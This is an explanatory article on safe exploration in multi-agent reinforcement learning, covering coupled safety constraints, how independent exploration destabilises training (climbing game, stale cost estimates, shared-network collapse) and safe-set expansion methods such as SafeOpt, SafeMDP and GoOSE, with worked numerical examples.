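# Safe exploration when several agents learn together

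## What does it mean for several learning agents to explore safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's joint angles or the layout of a game board), chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

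To improve, an agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose results it does not yet know. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. At ε = 0.1, it picks randomly on one step in ten on average, and the method does not distinguish a harmless experiment from one that drives a robot into a wall. Research on safe exploration tries to prevent such harm while still letting the agent learn.

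### Several agents in one environment

When several agents learn together, researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. The agents share a set of states, and each has its own set of actions. At every step they all choose at once, and their choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines the game so that the joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state, P(s′ | s, a). The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions.

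*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts training methods by how much the agents share. At one extreme, a central controller chooses every agent's action, both during and after training, which requires fast and reliable communication. At the other extreme, each agent learns independently, updating its policy from its own experience and treating the other agents as part of the environment. An early version is independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps its own estimate of the reward it can expect. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this method to work by Tan in 1993.

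Centralised training with decentralised execution, the most common arrangement, lies between these extremes. During training, the algorithm may use anything available, including the other agents' policies and parts of the state that no single agent can observe. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The extra information helps with learning, but it does not by itself stop a trial from going wrong, since the agents still have to try joint actions to discover their effects. Amato also notes that fully separate learning is the only option when there is no centralised training phase, for instance because nobody has a suitable simulator. The agents must then learn from live interaction without prior coordination, and a bad trial may do real damage.

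### Two agents and one unsafe combination

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show how adding a second agent changes the problem. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Every joint action is safe except (1,1), and the team earns the most at (1,0).

Action 1 is safe for agent 1 if agent 2 plays 0 and unsafe if agent 2 plays 1, so its safety cannot be determined without knowing agent 2's action, however much data is collected about agent 1. Assigning probabilities to the actions does not remove this dependence. Suppose agent 1 plays 1 with probability p and agent 2 independently plays 1 with probability q. The unsafe pair then occurs with probability pq. Agent 1 controls only p, and the risk it runs by playing 1 is q, which depends on agent 2's policy.

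A safety requirement of this kind is a coupled constraint, meaning that whether the agents satisfy it depends on the behaviour of more than one of them. A torque limit on a robot arm is not coupled, because the arm's controller can check the limit against its own commands. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for costs. Some team costs are a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action alone, so each agent can limit its own term. Many team costs cannot be split this way, and the survey gives collision avoidance as an example.

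The 0/1 case has the same property, and the proof takes a few lines. Charge a cost of 1 for (1,1) and 0 for everything else, and suppose the cost were a sum f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂). Then

f₁(1) + f₂(1) = [f₁(1) + f₂(0)] + [f₁(0) + f₂(1)] − [f₁(0) + f₂(0)] = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0,

although the cost of (1,1) is 1. No pair of separate costs reproduces the constraint exactly, and separate lists of permitted actions, which together form an action rectangle, run into similar trouble.

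*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) treats safety among several agents as an emergent property that concerns the coupling of all of them. Much of the research has nevertheless used constraints on individual agents. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) called this the typical choice and wrote that the field had yet to investigate the benefits of joint, team-wide constraints. Individual constraints can still be coupled. If two robots each have their own limit on collisions, the number of collisions each one has depends partly on where the other goes.

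Two vehicles that reach a junction without signals at the same moment face much the same problem as the two agents. Here 0 stands for waiting and 1 for entering. Either vehicle can enter safely if the other waits. If both wait, they are safe but make no progress, and if both enter, they collide.

At a real junction, safety also depends on when the cars act. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop. If two cars are both still at that speed 10 metres from the crossing, neither can stop before it. An action can therefore be harmless when the agent takes it and still lead to a state from which every available joint action is dangerous. The 0/1 example has only one state, so it omits this risk, which a physical system has to check for.

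### How strict is the requirement?

The word "safe" also does not specify how much risk the designer will accept. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formal versions of a safety constraint for a single agent. In practice, these differ mainly in whether they limit average cost, guarantee safety with high probability, or ban any violation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an earlier survey in control theory and robotics made a similar division into soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

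**A limit on expected accumulated cost.** The designer attaches a cost to each undesirable event, adds up the costs over a run, and requires the average over many runs to stay below a limit d:

E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T)] ≤ d.

A Markov game with limits of this form is a constrained Markov game. The formulation is popular partly because accumulated cost has the same mathematical form as accumulated reward, so many existing methods still apply. However, individual runs can differ widely from the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example in which an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the damage. If expected damage must not exceed c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. With c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is exactly 5, but one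 run in six does no damage and about a third of runs do more than 5. Under the stricter rule that damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then goes right in every run.

**A high-probability guarantee at each step** requires the chance of a violation on any given step to stay below a small number δ. Small risks accumulate over many steps. If the steps are independent, a system that is safe with probability 99% on each one has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter requirement, that the agent remain in the safe region for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

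A tight enough average-cost limit can substitute for a whole-run guarantee, as Wachi and colleagues show, because the chance of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. But such a limit can be far too cautious. If a policy enters the unsafe region in 1% of runs and then stays there for 100 steps, its chance of failure is only 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

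Under a **no-violation** requirement, the constraint must hold with probability 1 at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where researchers have wanted this even while the agent is learning. Wachi and colleagues note that the requirement usually lowers the reward, since the agent has fewer policies to choose from.

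The 0/1 example shows how these requirements differ. Suppose the two agents face the same choice 100 times, and each uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Half of an agent's random choices are the action it already prefers, so it plays the other action on 5% of steps.

| Behaviour | Chance of (1,1) per step | Expected number in 100 steps | Chance of at least one in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer 0, both explore | 0.25% | 0.25 | 22% |
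| Agent 1 prefers 1, agent 2 prefers 0, both explore | 4.75% | 4.75 | 99% |
| Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 plays 0, neither explores | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When agent 1 prefers 1 and both agents explore, the pair meets a limit of five expected violations per 100 steps and a requirement that each step be safe with probability 95%, but it almost always breaks a ban on violations. Agent 2 behaves identically in the first two rows of the table. Only agent 1's preference changes, and that change multiplies the risk by 19.

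### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

The last row of the table describes the finished policy, (1,0) with exploration switched off. It never produces a violation and passes all three requirements. The same two agents may well have reached (1,1) many times during training. A claim that a method is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to training, the finished policy, or both.

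Wachi and colleagues divide existing single-agent algorithms the same way. Methods that aim for safety only after convergence tend to use accumulated costs, while methods that guarantee it during training tend to use constraints that apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as safety in both periods, but they write that most theoretical results cover only the final policy, and that keeping the intermediate policies safe is much harder. Doing so typically requires extra assumptions, such as a policy already known to be safe at the start. The two-agent example shows why. If nobody has told the agents that (1,1) is unsafe, and they can't infer it from the other three pairs, they can only find out by playing it.

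Researchers can disagree about whether an algorithm is "safe during training". Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used single-agent algorithm, tries to keep the expected cost within its limit at every update. Kushwaha and colleagues say it guarantees that each new policy nearly satisfies the constraint. Wachi and colleagues list it as having no safety guarantee, either during training or after convergence, and Mestres and colleagues write that methods of this family generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning. Part of the disagreement probably arises because the guarantee is for an idealised update and includes an error term, whereas a working implementation relies on approximations and on costs estimated from samples.

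Mestres and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by no more than a margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. This guarantee applies to policies, so individual runs can still be unsafe. With a 1% limit on the chance of a collision, 1,000 runs per update and 500 updates, policies that always met the limit could still cause about 5,000 collisions on average. In their experiments, the policies were trained in simulation before being transferred to a humanoid robot and a small drone, so crashes during training damaged no hardware. They acknowledge that the practical implementation does not meet some of the assumptions behind the proofs.

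Where the trials take place matters as much as how many fail. Wachi and colleagues observe that learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids unsafe exploration during training, because the agent does not act in the real environment until it has finished learning. However, the policy it learns can still be unsafe.

Unstable training is a different problem from either kind of violation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the possible results of independent learning, and all of these can happen without an accident. For example, if the two agents keep swapping roles at the same moment, from (1,0) to (0,1) and back, they never settle, but they also never play (1,1). Violations can also happen without instability. In the second row of the table, both agents' preferences stay fixed, yet they produce nearly five violations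 in every 100 steps. Instability can lead to violations when one agent has learned that an action is safe and the other then changes its policy, because the first agent's safety estimate is now out of date.

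## Why can independent exploration destabilise training?

Single-agent learning algorithms assume that an action taken in a given state has the same mix of results late in training as it had at the start. Most convergence proofs for these algorithms depend on that assumption, and it fails once a second agent is learning too, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, explain. For agent i, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action aᵢ is

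Pᵢᵗ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∏ πⱼᵗ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do (a₋ᵢ), the product runs over those agents, and t marks the point in training. The environment's own rule P stays fixed, but the other agents' policies πⱼᵗ do not. At the junction from the previous section, the risk of entering may therefore be 5% early in training and 50% later.

An independent learner's environment is non-stationary because its partners are also learning, but it sees only the effects of their changes. When an action that used to earn a high reward starts earning a low one, the partner may have changed its policy for good or made a single exploratory move, or the environment may be noisy. The learner should relearn only if the change is lasting, but it cannot tell whether it is. Claus and Boutilier (1998) observed in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in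 Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that independent Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles. Exploration affects both whether the strategies settle and which ones the agents settle on.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised a small game that shows the second effect. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table. The last row and column give each action's average payoff when the partner chooses uniformly at random.

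| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is (a,a), which pays 11. But an independent Q-learner estimates the average payoff of each of its own actions across its partner's actions, and early in training the partner acts almost at random. Action a then averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, and both agents come to prefer c. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it action shadowing when a partner's poor choices make a good action look bad. The specific form here is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse action because it does tolerably well whatever the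 partner does.

Agents that initially prefer a will also abandon it if they explore enough. Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability q and divides the rest equally between b and c. Agent 1 then earns an average of 11q − 15(1 − q) from a and 2.5(1 − q) from c, so a is better only if q exceeds about 0.61. For agent 2, the threshold is 0.65. An epsilon-greedy partner that prefers a plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, so the pair stays at (a,a) only while ε is below about 0.52, but training often starts with ε at or near 1.

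The agents' next choices depend on how far exploration falls. Palmer and colleagues trace the path from (c,c) to (b,b). Once agent 2 plays c nearly all the time, agent 1 switches to b because it earns 6 there instead of 5 from c. Agent 2 can then earn 7 by switching to b as well. With uniform random exploration, the payoffs imply that agent 1 switches when ε falls to about 0.12 and agent 2 when it falls to about 0.08.

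The agents stop improving at (b,b) because it is a Nash equilibrium, a joint action where neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. If one agent tries a while the other plays b, its reward falls from 7 to −30. To discover that (a,a) gives a reward of 11, both agents have to try a on the same step. With ε = 0.05, that happens about once in 3,600 steps, and the many solo attempts in between keep the estimated value of a near −29.

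If the −30 entries stand for accidents, the climb also makes training less safe. Action c is the only one that cannot lead to an accident, whatever the partner does. With ε = 0.2 and both agents preferring c, an accident occurs only when one happens to try a and the other b, on about 0.9% of steps. With ε = 0.05 and both preferring b, an accident requires only one agent to try a while the other plays b, which happens on about 3.2% of steps. The accident rate more than triples even though ε is a quarter of its earlier value. Lowering ε over the course of training, which is standard practice, therefore does not guarantee a steady fall in risk.

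Claus and Boutilier found that agents also favour caution in their penalty game. Two good joint actions each give a reward of 10, and a cautious one gives 2. If the agents aim for different good joint actions, they receive a negative reward k. When an agent's partner chooses at random among its three actions, each good action averages (10 + k)/3 and the cautious one averages 2/3, so the cautious action looks better whenever k is below −8. When k is around −100, the agents almost always settle on the cautious joint action.

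Seeing the partner's actions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe what the partner does and keep a separate value for every joint action. With ordinary Q-learning, these did only slightly better than independent learners. A joint-action learner may have a high value estimate for (a,a), but it still chooses its own action by averaging the joint values over what it expects the partner to do.

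### Many agents exploring at once

Each extra agent adds its own random moves. Matignon and colleagues define global exploration as the probability that at least one of n agents explores on a given step, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ if each explores independently with probability ε. For safety, the probability that two or more explore together is often more important, since a coupled constraint may fail only for unusual combinations. It equals

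1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ − nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

With ε = 0.05 the two quantities grow as follows.

| Agents | At least one explores | At least two explore |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 26.4% |

If each agent explores independently on 5% of steps, a pair explores together on 0.25% of steps, but in a team of ten, two or more agents explore together on about 8.6%. An engineer who had checked each agent's exploratory moves one at a time, with the other nine following their usual policies, would have checked none of these combinations. Many of them will be harmless, for instance because the exploring robots are in different rooms. To bring the team's figure down to 0.25%, each agent would have to explore on about 0.76% of steps, less than a sixth as often, and learning would slow accordingly.

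The same random moves disturb learning. For any one agent in the team of ten, at least one partner is exploring on 37% of steps. Matignon and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the alter-exploration problem. An agent that makes an exploratory move hasn't necessarily changed its policy, but if its partners adapt to the move too quickly, their own policies change, and the exploring agent then has to adapt to them. Matignon and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle and add that exploration can destroy an optimal policy that an agent has already learned.

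One proposed remedy is for all agents to explore on the same steps. In the climbing game this would help the pair find (a,a), because both would try new actions together. It would also concentrate the untested combinations of actions in fewer steps. If ten agents each explore independently on 5% of steps, two or more explore at once on 8.6% of steps. Exploring in unison reduces that to 5%, but all ten agents then depart from their usual behaviour on each of those steps.

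Taking turns, by contrast, can help in the 0/1 example but not in the climbing game. If both agents in the 0/1 example prefer 0 and only one may explore at a time, they never play (1,1). This protection fails once agent 1 prefers action 1, because agent 2 can then produce (1,1) by exploring alone. In the climbing game, taking turns leaves the agents stuck at (b,b), and every solo attempt at action a causes an accident.

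### Safety estimates that go out of date

An agent that learns costs by trial and error averages over its partner's behaviour in the same way. In the 0/1 example, with a cost of 1 for (1,1), suppose that early in training each agent plays 1 on 5% of steps. Each then finds that action 1 has an expected cost of 0.05. If the designer permits any action whose expected cost is below 0.1, both agents may begin to use it. If each comes to play 1 with probability 0.9, the pair (1,1) occurs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expected cost per step is also 0.81. Both agents' estimates were accurate for their partner's early behaviour, but that behaviour has since changed. More data from the early period would only have made them more confident in an estimate that no longer holds.

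How long the error lasts depends on how quickly the agents discount old results. If each agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, a single collision raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.145. This is above the limit, so the agent stops using action 1.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values, tends to react more slowly. Many of its algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Palmer and colleagues point out that with several learners, the buffer often supplies outdated transitions, recorded when the partners had different policies. If a buffer holds 100,000 results of action 1, all from the early period, and each new result replaces the oldest, the average cost in the buffer after m new plays is 0.05 + 0.85m/100,000. It reaches 0.1 only after about 5,900 plays, about 5,300 of which end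 in (1,1). A real buffer would also hold results of action 0, so the correction would come sooner, but the delay grows with the size of the buffer.

The drawback of fast forgetting is that an agent can overreact to its partner's exploration. The agent that raised its estimate to 0.145 after one collision would have done the same if its partner had only been exploring, and it would have given up a good action because of one random move.

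Filtering the stored experience is difficult for a related reason. Some methods select the most informative experiences by their temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the value an agent predicted and the value implied by what happened next. A large error should indicate something unfamiliar, but Kota, Fan and colleagues report in *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the error can stay high in states the agents visit all the time, because their partners keep changing. That makes it a poor measure of novelty. It might still be useful for safety, since old cost estimates deserve little trust in a familiar state where predictions keep failing.

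### Cycles of coordination and collapse

Agents that correct their estimates at the same time can cycle. Suppose each driver at the junction responds to what the other did at their last encounter, and both update together. After an encounter in which both waited, each finds that entering is safe, so both enter and collide. Each then finds that waiting would have been better, so both wait, and they go on colliding at every second encounter. If the drivers update in turn instead, the first enters, the second keeps waiting, and they stay at (1,0). Randomness in real learners would probably break such a perfect alternation, but the example shows that timing alone can determine whether agents settle.

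In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) measured less regular cycles. Groups of agents learned to reach a single goal on square grids of 8 to 32 cells a side, with agents occupying about 3% to 50% of the cells. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of size and density, each with up to 1,500 training episodes and 50 random seeds, and scored each combination by how often every agent reached the goal and by how much the TD error varied, a proxy for non-stationarity.

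The results fall into three regimes. On small, sparse grids the agents coordinated and training was stable. On large or crowded grids they jammed, and hardly any episode ended with all of them at the goal. In a fragile region between the two, coordination repeatedly emerged and broke down. For example, 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid settled quickly, while 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid went through cycles of collapse and recovery, even though they had far more room.

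The boundaries between the regimes are less firm than the term "phase" suggests, because Yamaguchi set the threshold for each score at the 60th percentile of the tested combinations. Testing different grids would move the boundaries. The main maps show high stability on small grids, but an appendix describes larger swings in TD error there. The discrepancy may arise because the maps use only the last quarter of training.

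The paper's causal test also has a gap. When Yamaguchi removed the label each agent used to identify itself, the three regimes disappeared, and Yamaguchi concluded that differences between agents drive the instability. Removing the label makes the agents alike, but their shared policy still changes as they learn, so each agent still faces partners whose behaviour shifts.

The agents all used one network and one replay buffer, so they were not fully separate learners, although the paper describes them that way. Yamaguchi also did not count accidents, so the experiment shows how coordination can appear and disappear but not how much harm that would cause.

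The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, lists destabilising dynamics among seven risk factors for systems of interacting AI agents, on the grounds that agents that adapt to one another can create dangerous feedback loops and become hard to predict. The report does not estimate how often exploration causes these problems.

### Failures that come from sharing a network

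Training all agents through a single network often speeds up learning because each agent benefits from the others' experience. It can also cause a failure that is easy to mistake for a consequence of independent learning. This failure occurs in simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which an agent can gain by defecting although the group does best if everyone cooperates.

In these simulations, 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid played against their four neighbours. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours, and all agents shared and trained one Q-network. Cooperation was measured after training, with learning switched off and randomness in the agents' choices fixed at a low level, and averaged over 5,000 steps and 30 random seeds. When the payoff parameter that controls the loss from defection was 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high at training exploration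 strengths up to 0.2 and fell steadily above that.

Value estimates stayed bounded and the network converged, but the estimated difference between cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Exploration had damaged the finished policy without causing any oscillation that an engineer might have noticed. When the agents also received signals for the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. This suggests that the problem arose partly because the same local situation meant different things at different stages of learning.

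The collapse reportedly disappears when agents keep separate networks. A more detailed comparison, with ten groups of 90 agents that each shared a network, gave mixed results. The groups tolerated harsher payoffs under strong exploration than under moderate exploration, whereas the single network only got worse. But the groups started out cooperating much less, so collapse had to be defined as cooperation below 0.15 for them and below 0.55 for the single network. The experiment is good evidence that sharing a network can contribute to a collapse, but weaker evidence that separating the networks prevents it. It does not show that independent learning is the cause.

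### When separate learners do settle

Independent learners often converge. In one of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents earn 10 if they choose matching actions and nothing otherwise. Over 100 trials, the agents coordinated within about 50 rounds, reaching each of the two good outcomes about half the time. Their exploration favoured actions that seemed better and became less random over time. Claus and Boutilier concluded that, under these conditions, independent learners in fully cooperative repeated games converge to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Full cooperation matters because the agents all receive the same reward, so none gains at another's expense.

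Independent learning has also done better on larger tasks than the climbing game might suggest. Matignon and colleagues list successful uses of decentralised learning in controlling a robotic manipulator, moving objects with several robots and managing urban traffic. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call independent learning an effective baseline in many cooperative tasks.

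*High Entropy Leads to Symmetry Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger form of convergence for cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of the state. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for keeping action choices random. If that reward is large enough, an idealised form of policy-gradient learning, with a separate adjustable value for every action in every situation, reaches the same joint policy wherever it starts.

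This kind of convergence is not necessarily safe. Suppose the two cars at a junction are interchangeable. If learning ends at the same joint policy from every starting point, swapping the cars cannot change that policy, so both must enter with the same probability p. They then collide with probability p², which is zero only if neither ever enters. At p = 0.5, one car gets through alone half the time and the two collide a quarter of the time. The proof also covers only reward, and convergence is harder to establish when separate learners must satisfy a shared constraint. Aydeniz and colleagues use entropy for a different purpose, to encourage exploration under a limit on cost.

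Other methods help independent learners by giving less weight to bad results, which their partners' actions may have caused. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than expected than when it is better. Lenient learning ignores many bad results at first and fewer as experience accumulates. Palmer and colleagues tested deep versions of both in a firefighting game built on the climbing game. Both methods mostly found good joint policies in a layout where the two agents could see each other while making the decisive choice, but settled on worse ones in a layout where they could not. A new method consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts by discarding episodes with returns outside a learned range, which tend to be episodes where coordination failed.

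Forgiveness carries a risk when the bad results are accidents. Consider an action that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so that its true average is −0.1. A hysteretic learner with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − Q) = 0.01 × 0.1 × (Q + 10),

which gives Q ≈ 0.88. An action that loses on average looks almost as good as one that never fails. A learner could avoid this by keeping a separate cost estimate and updating it at the same rate in both directions, leaving the optimism to apply only to reward.

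Schäfer and colleagues try to direct exploration to where it is useful. In their method, EMAX, each agent trains several value functions from different starting points and on different samples of experience. It explores by choosing the action with the highest value of

mean estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates,

where β now sets the strength of the exploration bonus. Schäfer and colleagues argue that the estimates disagree most where the reward depends on what the partners do. Two robots that must lift an object together will therefore practise near the object and not in an empty corner of the room. Averaging the estimates also makes the learning targets steadier, and after training the agent takes whichever action most of its value functions prefer.

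EMAX improved final returns by 185% over independent deep Q-learning across 11 tasks in which each agent had its own reward. In another 21 tasks with a common reward, Schäfer and colleagues report that adding EMAX produced gains of 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for VDN and 538% for QMIX. VDN and QMIX train the agents' value functions jointly. Each task had five runs, and gradients varied less with EMAX. These results are good evidence that better exploration can reduce some of the problems of learning together. Newer methods aim to improve exploration in other ways. In *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward exploration of behaviour that appears to cause the team's success. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo et al. (2026) keep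 second-best actions available so that the team can adjust when the best joint action changes.

Schäfer and colleagues measured returns and training stability but not accidents, which their exploration bonus may well increase. In the 0/1 example, action 0 never leads to a penalty, while the result of action 1 depends on the partner. Disagreement is therefore greatest for action 1, and the bonus pushes both agents towards it. Subtracting the disagreement would make them more cautious, but it would also keep them away from the situations where they most need to learn to coordinate.

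## How does a learner expand a safe set, and does the method carry over to several agents?

Safe-set expansion uses uncertainty to restrict what an agent tries, whereas EMAX and similar methods use it to draw agents to the choices they know least about. The agent starts with a few choices it knows to be safe, tries only those it can already certify as safe, and uses the results to certify more. For a single agent in an unchanging environment, the method's guarantees are among the strongest in safe exploration because they cover every trial made during learning.

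The standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It searches for the best setting by trying one at a time and observing a noisy result, without trying any whose true result falls below a threshold. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendation and on therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord.

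### One expansion by hand

Let q(v) measure how safe a point v is, with v safe if q(v) ≥ 0. The agent does not know q, but it can take noisy measurements of q at the points it visits. The methods assume that q is smooth. If q could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring points, the agent could only find out whether a point is safe by visiting it.

They model q with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. At every point, the process supplies an estimate μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v), and each measurement updates both. A function called the kernel determines how strongly a measurement at one point affects the estimates at others. The agent then computes a lower and an upper confidence bound,

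l(v) = μ(v) − βσ(v) and u(v) = μ(v) + βσ(v),

where a larger β makes it more cautious.

The pessimistic rule certifies a point v if the current safe set contains some point z for which

l(z) − L·d(v,z) ≥ 0.

Here d(v,z) is the distance between v and z, and the Lipschitz constant L is the most that q can change per unit of distance. The rule assumes that q has its lowest plausible value at z and falls as steeply as L allows from z to v.

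Suppose a robot stands at position 0 in a corridor with positions one unit apart, and L = 1. A measurement gives μ(0) = 1.8 and σ(0) = 0.1, so with β = 3 the lower bound is 1.5. If that bound is correct, every point within 1.5 units is guaranteed to be safe. Position 1 qualifies, since 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but position 2 does not, since 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The robot moves to position 1, measures again and continues.

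| Position measured | Lower bound there | Worst case one position further | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Position 1 certified |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Position 2 certified |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Position 3 not certified |

The robot stops at position 2, although position 3 may well be safe. More measurements at position 2 could raise the lower bound there, but only up to the true value. If that value is 0.8, the rule will never certify position 3. The robot also cannot reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe gap. *GoSafe* (2021) therefore describes SafeOpt as guaranteed to find the best choice connected to the initial safe set, which may not be the best safe choice overall.

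The result depends heavily on L. If the designer sets L to 2, the lower bound of 1.5 is too low to certify position 1, and the robot never moves. If the true value is 2 but the designer sets L to 1, the rule certifies position 1 even though q could be as low as −0.5 there.

### Making sure the agent can return

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but a robot has to move through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if the state passes the pessimistic test and the robot can both reach it from the existing safe set and return through certified states. Without the return condition, a robot could roll into a crater with a safe floor and never get out. SafeMDP can check these paths only if movement is deterministic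 and the result of every action is known in advance.

Among the points that pass the safety test, the algorithm looks for expanders, which are points where a favorable measurement could certify new points as safe, and visits the most uncertain one. If the assumptions hold, every state along its path is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm also explores the entire region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements.

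Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of a Mars terrain model. The area had a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe action. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

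These runs did not use the settings in the proof. The theorem puts the bounds √β standard deviations from the mean, with

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where B limits how rough q can be and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal. Even if B is negligible and γ is 1, the formula gives a width of about 90 standard deviations at t = 1 and δ = 0.05. The experiment fixed β at 2, for a width of about 1.4. For a normal distribution, a lower bound set that close to the mean is too high about 8% of the time. The rover had some protection from another source, because the safety limit was a slope of 25° although it could climb 30°. The test is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not confirm the proven failure rate.

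### Expanding only where it helps

Mapping the whole safe region wastes measurements if the robot only needs to cross it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore developed GoOSE, which adds safety checks to an existing algorithm that has none. GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the points that the agent may visit now. The optimistic set contains those that might still turn out to be safe, and its rule replaces the lower bound with the upper one:

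u(z) − L·d(v,z) − ε ≥ 0.

The small margin ε stops the agent from spending endless measurements on borderline cases.

At the start of the corridor example, the upper bound at position 0 is 2.1. With ε = 0.1, the optimistic rule applied once reaches position 2, since 2.1 − 2 − 0.1 = 0, whereas the pessimistic rule reaches only position 1. GoOSE applies both rules repeatedly, so the optimistic set can extend further through points whose upper bounds are still high.

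The existing algorithm proposes a goal from the optimistic set. If the goal is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent measures certified points that could help decide whether the goal is safe, until it can certify the goal or rule it out. GoOSE also speeds up certification by repeating the certification step within each iteration. In a chain of m points where the lower bound at each point certifies the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one.

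In 64 simulated Mars scenarios, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first path to the goal. Another algorithm, SEO, needed 38% as many and travelled far less, but it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each iteration and was not guaranteed to find a path.

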